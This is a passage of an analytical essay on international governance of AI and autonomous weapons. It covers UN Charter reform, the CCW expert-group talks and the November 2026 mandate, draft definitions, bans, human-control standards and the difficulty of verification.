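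The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and insisted on keeping its veto. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan's main points by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement and went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The nuclear arrangements that lasted came from treaties separate from the Charter. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, began work in 1957 under its own statute. It reports to the UN but is not formally a specialised agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, bars most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. It exempts the five states that had already tested them, which hold the permanent seats in the Security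 Council today. France and China did not join until 1992.

The outdated Charter therefore did not stop governments from making binding nuclear law. The Soviet position mattered far more. Moscow rejected international control in 1946, when only the Americans had the bomb, but by the 1960s both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting it. This is good evidence that a treaty can work when the leading powers share an interest. But the treaty took effect a quarter of a century after Hiroshima, and by then the number of nuclear-armed states had risen from one to five. AI is also harder to contain than the bomb was in 1945, because private companies develop it and anyone can copy a finished model.

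### Missing power or refusal?

Amending the Charter is worth pursuing if the UN lacks a legal power it needs. It is much less useful if the real obstacle is that certain states refuse to be bound and the amendment would need their ratification. The answer differs somewhat between the three technologies.

The obstacle to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that some states refuse one. The CCW's parties can already adopt a binding protocol whenever they agree on it, and the General Assembly can open separate negotiations by majority vote. The United States and Russia were among the six states that voted against the Assembly's resolution of December 2025. Either could keep a Charter amendment on the subject from taking effect.

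Frontier AI is a closer case, because no international body can now make rules for the companies that develop the most capable models. States could fill this gap by treaty, and the Security Council could bind the countries that stayed out with an order under Chapter VII, unless a permanent member vetoed it. A Charter amendment would need ratification by all five permanent members. If all five were ready to accept binding limits on AI, the Council could impose them within days without an amendment. If any of them refused, neither an amendment nor a Council order would work. Refusal is the realistic case for now, as the United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

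Neither explanation fits synthetic media well. The General Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention without a vote, so no great power stopped it, and states can already criminalize harmful deepfakes under their own law. The convention still needs ratifications, and governments disagree about where fraud and abuse end and free expression begins. A new Charter power would not secure those ratifications or settle that disagreement. It might make agreement harder, since many democracies would be wary of letting an international majority regulate what people may publish.

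### What advocates can answer

The permanent five have to agree to each Security Council resolution, but they would have to ratify an amendment limiting the veto only once. The limit would then apply to every later dispute, including disputes about technologies that nobody had foreseen. Advocates of Charter review can therefore accept that refusal is the obstacle and still want to change the Charter, because the veto makes refusal so effective.

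The veto also weakens treaties that the great powers have joined. A permanent member can ratify a treaty and later use its veto to protect itself or an ally from the consequences of a violation. Haner compares the veto to a "get out of jail, free" card. This happened with the treaty on chemical weapons. In 2015 the Security Council set up a team to identify who had used such weapons in Syria. After the team blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for a sarin attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team closed in November 2017. The same could happen to any AI treaty that relied on the Council to enforce it.

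In June 2018 the treaty's members then voted 82 to 24 to let its own organisation identify the attackers, a decision Russia could not veto. Negotiators of an AI treaty could likewise let its parties investigate violations and suspend benefits by majority vote. The parties would still lack the Security Council's power to require every state to impose sanctions, so the advocates' point about enforcement holds for the most serious cases.

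A second reply is that a conference could change the bargaining even if it changed no article. Ryan values it as a formal forum where the wider membership could set out the changes it wants. Heba Aly and David McNair, writing in The Independent, accept that powerful countries will ignore rules when it suits them, but think other countries can gain strength by acting together. Those countries have something to bargain with on AI. Dutch and Japanese firms make machines essential to chip factories, South Korean firms make much of the memory in AI chips, and the leading AI companies want customers everywhere. If these countries agreed on common conditions for access, the United States and China would have to take them into account.

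Governments could do the same in talks on an AI treaty, however, without also having to settle the veto and the membership of the Security Council. Bellion-Jourdan, who favours careful preparation for a conference, warns that states may fear repeating the long and difficult talks on Council reform. Attaching AI to that dispute would give governments more to trade, but any state unhappy about Council seats could then hold up the rules on AI.

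The permanent five may not always refuse to amend the Charter. Peace Magazine's *A Bold Campaign to Confront Global Crisies* (2026) argues that their future leaders might accept reforms that look impossible now, especially if conditions worsen and public pressure grows. A serious AI accident could have that effect, but it would also make those leaders readier to sign a treaty or support a Security Council resolution, either of which could take effect sooner than an amendment. Daley expects the rethinking of global governance to take decades rather than years. Governments that want binding limits on AI before then will have to seek them under the current Charter.

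## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

The parties to the CCW have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, and most of them now want to negotiate a protocol. A few military powers, above all the United States and Russia, have used the consensus rule to block negotiations. Article 8 of the convention requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention itself in 1980, which was without a vote. In practice the parties also need consensus on what to discuss, who may speak and what instructions to give their experts, so an opponent can stop a treaty long before a text exists.

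### From informal talks to a draft

In 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene a meeting "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Informal meetings followed each year from 2014 to 2016. The 2016 CCW Review Conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works by consensus. Despite its name, it is open to every party to the convention, and many of its speakers are diplomats.

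The group's main early result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed in November 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (which limits whom and what armies may attack and how) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The military powers could easily accept the principles because they mostly restated existing law and left open whether new law was needed.

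In December 2021 the CCW Review Conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with the existing protocols as one example to follow (UN, 2022). Two weeks earlier, a US official had rejected a binding agreement and proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021). In 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was still "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty. According to the magazine, the US government feared that a treaty would hamper legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it.

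In July 2023, Secretary-General Guterres called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The CCW's parties responded that November by giving the expert group its first three-year mandate. The experts were to "consider and formulate" the elements of a possible instrument, all by consensus, and the mandate left open whether that instrument would be legally binding. The ambassador who read out the mandate in the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called this a "carefully crafted formula". The elements could end up in a treaty or a voluntary code, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both agree to work on them.

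The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the elements in a draft called the rolling text and revised it between sessions. The 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state can therefore accept one paragraph provisionally and withdraw its acceptance if it dislikes another. This makes it safer to offer a compromise, but it also keeps the whole text open until the last day, when a single holdout has the most leverage.

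In a joint paper of November 2025, UN (2025), some 40 states called the rolling text a "sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate". During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. Many of the additional states were African. The parties could have acted on such support at their annual meetings, but in 2025 they skipped the general debate and met for only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

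### The weakened report of September 2026

The expert group held its last session under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In den Bosch opened it by reminding delegates that their task was to formulate elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more" (UN Transcripts). They adopted a report by consensus on the final day.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down", but adds that it left the door open for a decision in November and that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules. The proposed bans were the main loss. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) cites a working paper in which the ICRC said that the group had been unable to agree on the substance of any prohibition or restriction. The remaining text was mostly general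 principles of humanitarian law. According to the ICRC, a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable had broad support but was missing from the final text.

The United States and Russia made many of the cuts, though other states shared their aim. According to a UN transcript of the session, Türkiye said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards. So a state could join the consensus on a paragraph and, in the same meeting, deny that it had accepted anything new.

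### Four years of votes in New York

The General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. No single state can block them, and their requests have become more demanding.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (Assembly, 22 December) | 152 | 4 | 11 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views |
| 2024 (Assembly, 2 December) | 166 | 3 | 15 | States should hold informal consultations in New York |
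| 2025 (Assembly, 1 December) | 164 | 6 | 7 | The CCW should complete its elements with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 (First Committee, 29 October) | 163 | 5 | 9 | The CCW should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The 2026 figures are from the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every member has a seat. The full Assembly votes again on the committee's texts, usually in December. The five opponents in October were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, as Magnus Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). China abstained.

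Support has hardly changed since 2024, although calling for negotiations is a much bigger step than calling for consultations. The United States did not oppose the resolution in 2023 or 2024, but voted against it in 2025 and 2026.

The 163 votes still overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution asks only for "an instrument", which need not be binding. At the CCW Review Conference three weeks later, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted far fewer supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count is lower partly because only 128 states belong to the CCW. But even this count includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist.

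### Three plans for what should come next

The expert group's mandate ended with its September report. The group would have no instructions to continue unless the CCW Review Conference, due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, agreed on a new mandate. Governments and officials proposed three plans before the conference.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that same year. They argued that states should settle their remaining differences by negotiating, without another round of discussions first. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable. His plan also called for a protocol, but gave negotiators 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

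In a paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding document, because states could update it as technology and military practice changed and could apply it at once, without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Under its plan, a first version would be ready by the end of 2029, and the group would report to the next CCW Review Conference in 2031. Russia had earlier favoured open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

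| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | "Instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### A conference without an agenda

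The first dispute of the conference was over speaking rights, and it began on 12 and 13 November at the annual meetings of two CCW protocols, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosive remnants of war. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would consent only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this rule, the whole slot would have to end.

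Russia aimed its proposed conditions on observers at the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. The conditions would also have applied to the ICRC and to campaign groups, which have no vote and can influence the talks only by speaking and lobbying. Ireland called them "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to them, although it shared Russia's dislike of a weapons treaty.

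On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the CCW Review Conference at the opening session, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and it failed to formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the main purpose of such a conference. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document records these failures without saying who objected or why. Delegates still kept working on the mandate, partly behind closed doors, because nobody insisted that a decision needed an agenda first. A procedural objection therefore stops the talks only while a state chooses to press it.

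### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so the account is more reliable on how the wording changed than on who demanded each change.

Earlier in the week a clear majority had backed the Peruvian ambassador's plan. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording. The text now included "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate, as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is already a framework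 to which states attach protocols. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

During the night the majority gave way on the legal form. The "framework protocol" became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning, the draft required states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The session ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary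 of the Guardian's report.

Sources disagree about who blocked formal negotiations. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the block to Russia, while Jurist also names the United States. Both governments opposed a treaty mandate, but the United States published a detailed alternative, whereas Russia concentrated on procedure and individual words. Either government could have prevented a mandate on its own, and Russia refused so openly that the United States may not have needed to.

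The majority kept conceding because it had more to lose if the talks broke down. Without an agreed text, the expert group would have had no mandate, and talks in the CCW might have stopped. This worried supporters of a treaty far more than opponents, who were content with existing law. When a decision needs everyone's consent, the states that mind failure least have the most control over the wording, and their control grows as the deadline approaches.

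The loss of the word "protocol" probably matters more than the change of verb, which drew much of the commentary. UN bodies also use "elaborate" when they want a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding one. The word "convention" made the difference because a convention is a treaty, whereas an "instrument" can also be a code of conduct or a set of guidelines.

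### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The parties adopted the new mandate, set out in the conference's draft final document (CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1), with oral amendments. The expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether states need to codify that law or develop it further.

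The expert group's report will go to the 2028 meeting of the CCW's parties. It must recommend the instrument's legal status and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must adopt the report by consensus, so a recommendation for a protocol needs the agreement of the same governments that refused one in November, first in the group and again when the parties meet.

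The group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. In 2027 it will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the chair will report on progress when the parties meet from 10 to 12 November. 日本時事新聞 reports an estimated cost of $348,700 for ten days of meetings. The parties also added one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention, and they formally endorsed the elements in the September report.

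Governments made no further binding decision on autonomous weapons in the days that followed. The Security Council debate that Spoljaric addressed on 24 November did not change the mandate. The next negotiating date is 1 March 2027.

### A step forward or a failure?

According to Jurist, the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Swiss foreign ministry used the same phrase in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

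The ICRC regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, but saw the large majority in favour as a strong signal. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an "empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, warned that the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology on the battlefield.

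The sequence of mandates lends some support to the Swiss view. In 2021 the parties asked the expert group for possible measures, in 2023 for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for the instrument itself. Løvold goes a little too far in concluding that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, because the United States had wanted an expressly non-binding document and a process lasting until 2031, and it got neither. The deadline is 2028, as in the Peruvian ambassador's plan.

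However, the ICRC's judgment is more convincing on the legal status of the text, the question that matters most for a treaty. The parties left that status open in 2023 and have left it open again, after three years of work and with far more states asking for a binding result. The group has moved from listing elements to drafting full sentences, but no government has moved from opposing a protocol to accepting one. The mandate still allows the experts to propose prohibitions but no longer requires them to, and their September report shows that prohibitions are usually weakened or dropped when every state has to agree.

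### What consensus buys and what it costs

In 2024 Japan told the UN that it opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons but wanted "effective rules" more than legally binding ones. It considered the participation of all states with advanced technology essential, which is the usual argument for requiring consensus. 日本時事新聞 explains that a protocol without North Korea, Russia and China would restrict Japan's forces but not its neighbours' weapons.

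The CCW's best achievement supports the argument for consensus. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, including China, Russia and the United States. A protocol adopted by majority vote might not have attracted all three. But few armies saw much use for blinding lasers, so they gave up little by accepting the ban. Autonomous weapons are already in use, and several armies expect to depend on them, so with each year of talks they would have to give up more under a ban.

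Consensus also gives the agreed parts of a text more weight. For example, when the expert group adopted its elements in September, Russia and the United States accepted that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Lawyers and governments can hold them to that in later disputes, whatever happens to the protocol. But because both countries had to agree, the elements contained very little that either had opposed.

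The convention has produced little under its consensus rule. Its most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 and mainly concerns clearing up after a conflict. The parties last agreed on new limits on a type of weapon in 1996, when they tightened the protocol on mines and booby traps. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has changed from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". If it were still an aspiration, the parties could vote when efforts to agree had failed. A vote in November would probably have produced a different mandate, because two-thirds of the convention's 128 parties is 86, and the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

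After twelve years, there is little sign that keeping the military powers in the talks has changed their position, which weakens the case for consensus. The United States offered a voluntary code in 2021 and a non-binding document in 2026, and in the General Assembly it has moved towards open opposition. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Both attended throughout, but their participation has produced only some shared principles and a draft in progress, with no new duties for anyone. For this reason, some governments and campaigners are considering negotiations outside the CCW. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would damage confidence in the convention.

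Even if the present process succeeds, it will be slow. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and the 2003 protocol took effect three years after its adoption. If the expert group recommends a protocol in 2028 and the parties adopt it that November, the same pace would mean that the first binding rules on autonomous weapons apply from about the end of 2031.

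## What would a treaty on autonomous weapons prohibit?

Diplomats will resume work in Geneva in March 2027 from draft rules that do not yet bind anyone. The fullest public version is the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025, which contains a definition, some bans, a longer list of limits on use, and rules about responsibility. The report that the expert group adopted in September 2026 has a similar structure but much less detail. Both take an approach known among diplomats as two-tier, in which states would ban certain autonomous weapons completely and restrict how armies use the others.

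### The working definition

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The definition covers a weapon even if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand, or if an army uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

The group revised this wording in September 2026, and on the last day its chair read out an agreed interpretation, which a UN transcript records. Under this interpretation, a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. A ship's defensive gun that normally waits for a sailor's permission would count if it also had a mode for firing by itself.

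The chair's explanation implies that the definition excludes a weapon that attacks only a "specific group of targets" chosen by personnel, such as one formation of vehicles. A weapon would be covered if personnel gave it a class of targets, such as all tanks of a certain model, and left it to choose among them. Pentagon policy similarly treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or groups that a human operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). This category includes many guided missiles.

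Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that a few observers objected to the word "identify" because they feared it would narrow the definition. If the definition covers only weapons that do all three tasks alone, a state could have a person do the identifying and argue that the rules do not apply. The draft allows states to change the definition later or exclude some types of system.

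### Bans and limits

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also prohibits any use in which the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. By July 2026 the draft had a companion paragraph requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Together the two paragraphs would rule out weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

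An autonomous weapon that passes these tests is lawful, but the December draft recommends limits on how armies use it. Commanders should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it should destroy or disable itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, for example by learning during use. Before deployment, states should review its legality, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

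Most of these limits use the word "should", which is weaker than imposing a duty on states. Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected in March that the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, already requires its parties to review new weapons.

The September report is weaker still. Human Rights Watch found that it no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or the four requirements in the companion paragraph. The chair had also removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to the UN transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Without that paragraph, the elements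 do not stop a company from making and exporting a weapon that no army could lawfully use.

### Human control as a legal standard

In the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" consists mainly of advance decisions about targets, area and time, plus some means of stopping the weapon. "Control" in these texts cannot mean that a person approves every strike, because the definition covers only weapons that act without human intervention.

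Many campaigners want meaningful human control to be a requirement in its own right, so that a weapon that did not allow it would be illegal however well it performed. In the adopted report, however, control is a means of complying with humanitarian law. Türkiye saw no new legal standard in the report's references to control and added that they do not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. One army could therefore keep an operator on a live video link while another relied on settings chosen hours earlier, and both could claim to have followed the same paragraph.

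NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that the two countries also removed a provision requiring humans to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The December draft had no explicit rule of this kind. Its closest provision asked for a human assessment of the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's targeting functions. A duty to verify each target would have been much stricter and would have ruled out most autonomous attacks as the definition describes them.

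### The ICRC's additional rules

The ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted to add two rules. The more important one would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These objects stay military, unlike a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries troops but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

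Enemy fighters are lawful targets, so banning autonomous attacks on them would go beyond existing law. The ICRC supports such a ban mainly because a fighter who is wounded or surrendering becomes protected at once, and it struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups. On 3 December, less than two weeks after the CCW Review Conference ended, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban.

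Human Rights Watch also objects that an algorithm reduces people to data points and cannot understand the value of a life. Better sensors would not answer this objection, but critics can reply that an artillery shell does not understand the value of a life either. The argument about surrender is stronger because it relies on a protection that every government already accepts.

### One weapon, two missions

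Rules like these are easier to judge when applied to a particular attack. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, collects realistic situations for this purpose. The example here is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its operator sets it to search ten square kilometres for two hours.

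An autonomous munition can search an area for enemy air-defence radars by their signals, roughly as Israel's Harpy drone has done since the 1990s. It counts as autonomous because the operator chooses a class of targets and the software picks one. The December draft prohibits the attack if the area includes a civilian airport whose radar the software cannot distinguish from a military one, because the operator cannot limit the effects. The draft permits the same attack in open country with only military radars.

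The recommended limits then apply. The operator has already restricted the target type, area and time, and the munition's single warhead limits it to one attack. It also needs a way to abort or to disable itself when the two hours are up. The hardest requirement to meet is the commander's judgment about civilian harm, which has to cover the whole square for the full two hours. If a radar truck parks beside a clinic after ninety minutes, the munition does not assess the danger to patients. Near a town, a careful commander would shorten the search or keep a link open so that someone could stop the attack.

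On its second mission the munition looks for people carrying rifles. Suppose that 20,000 people are in the area and 50 of them are fighters. Even if the software recognises every fighter and mistakes only one civilian in a thousand for a fighter, it will wrongly match about 20 civilians, more than a quarter of its total matches. The figures are invented, but any search for a few fighters among many civilians has this problem. The December draft would prohibit such an attack in a town, because nobody could adequately limit its effects. The draft might permit the attack on a front line with no civilians left, although the munition would still have to recognise surrender.

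| Rules | Radar mission | Mission against people |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Permitted if the user can anticipate and limit the effects; limits on area, time and targets recommended | No explicit ban, but prohibited where the effects cannot be limited; states advised to attack only "military objects" |
| September 2026 report | Permitted if it complies with humanitarian law, with human control and judgment | The same test, with no special rule for people |
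| ICRC's proposal | Permitted, because a military radar is military by nature | Prohibited everywhere |

Taken literally, the December advice to attack only "military objects" would have excluded people, but it was gone by July.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia and the United States accept that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and see this as a reason not to write new prohibitions. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm, and many states must review the legality of new weapons before using them. Cherry, a US Marine Corps officer who had served on the American delegation, examines autonomous weapons under the first three rules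 and then in the military's ordinary process for choosing targets (2021).

That process matters to the argument because people make the important decisions before launch. A gunner who fires a long-range shell cannot call it back or see who walks into the street while it is in the air. The legal test is whether the decision to fire was reasonable given what the gunner knew, and the same test can apply to someone who launches an autonomous munition. The machine is not a moral agent, so responsibility stays with the people who use it.

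The American argument about precision implies that a ban could, in some cases, lead to more civilian deaths. If jamming cuts the radio link to a piloted drone, an army without autonomous munitions may shell the whole area instead. An autonomous weapon does not fire out of fear, and its designers can program it to abort when civilians appear. The duty to take precautions could even favour such a weapon if it were the least harmful one available. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, which the United States opposed, also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances".

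### Predictability, responsibility and speed

Supporters of a treaty also accept that existing law applies, but think specific limits should be added to its general duties. The CCW's parties have agreed to such limits before. In 1996 they required at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, even though humanitarian law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks with landmines.

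The comparison with a shell is also weaker than it looks, because a shell normally lands near where the gunner aimed, whereas an autonomous munition strikes wherever its sensors find a match. Its users will probably not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where", according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). They cannot weigh civilian harm properly without some idea of these things. Precision doesn't solve this, because a weapon can select the wrong target and hit it accurately.

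Governments that rely on existing law therefore have little obvious reason to remove the words "predictable" and "reliable". The chair noted that some delegations considered the terms in that paragraph neither agreed in humanitarian law nor uniformly understood. But Tan (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese-language article for Xinhua, that the Pentagon's 2023 directive has provisions similar to some of those cut from the UN text. Scharre's annotated edition (2023) shows that the directive also covers design and development. This suggests that Washington has objected less to the safeguards than to accepting them internationally. That may be changing, since President Trump ordered in June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days. Tan reports that the government had not published an update by late September.

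All sides agree that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but this does not guarantee that anyone will be guilty of a crime when a machine makes a mistake. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If an operator follows instructions when launching a tested weapon and it kills civilians through an error nobody foresaw, a court may have no one to convict. The operator's state can still owe compensation. Ordinary malfunctions already raise this problem, but it would arise more often if machines chose the targets.

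Speed makes supervision harder, because one person watching fifty munitions may have no time to use the abort button. But speed is the best argument for autonomy in missile defence, where waiting for a person could mean losing a ship. Limits by target type can address both concerns by allowing machines to fire quickly at incoming missiles but not at people.

The American and Russian argument is therefore convincing against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but much less convincing against specific limits. It relies heavily on weapons reviews, which each state conducts itself and usually keeps secret. Austria warned in September that without clearer law there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

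### What is documented in current wars

Autonomous weapons are already in use, but there is little published evidence of particular attacks. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Ukraine as an example of their use but does not give the number of strikes. In the best-known earlier case, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported in 2021 that forces there had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had killed someone without a human choosing the target.

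Many reports also do not clearly distinguish between software that finds a target and software that follows one. On some drones in Ukraine, a pilot picks a vehicle and software steers the drone over the last stretch in case jamming cuts the link. Because a person has selected the target, such an attack falls outside the definition as the chair interprets it. The wreckage of a drone that searched for a vehicle by itself would look much the same.

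The use of AI to suggest targets is better documented than fully autonomous attack. According to Washington Post reporting relayed by NV, US forces used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and Israel has made extensive use of AI in Gaza. These systems are not autonomous weapons under the draft definition if people then approve and carry out the strikes, though the approval may be hasty. A thousand targets a day is one about every 86 seconds, so a team that could review ten at once would have about 14 minutes for each. The draft rules would barely restrict this practice, although it may now endanger more civilians than fully autonomous attack does.

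### How could anyone check?

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs and test a factory for traces of nerve agent, but they cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether it is autonomous. Two identical drones can run different software, so that one waits for a person's command while the other chooses its own targets. An army can also change the software minutes after an inspector leaves. Counting chips, as proposed for frontier AI, would not help because a small, common processor is enough to run an autonomous weapon.

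Access to the software would only partly help inspectors. Modern image recognition depends on millions of numerical values set during training, and inspectors cannot tell from reading them how a drone will behave in smoke or snow. They would have to test the drone in many conditions, and armies fear that an enemy could use the results to deceive their weapons. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

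Governments have therefore concentrated on building trust. The United States suggested that states voluntarily describe how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, and India proposed a similar exchange of good practice. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) includes a paper Brazil submitted on a technical standard for confidence-building. Under the December draft, states would investigate suspected violations themselves. Such measures can show how a careful army works, but a government could leave out anything it wanted to hide.

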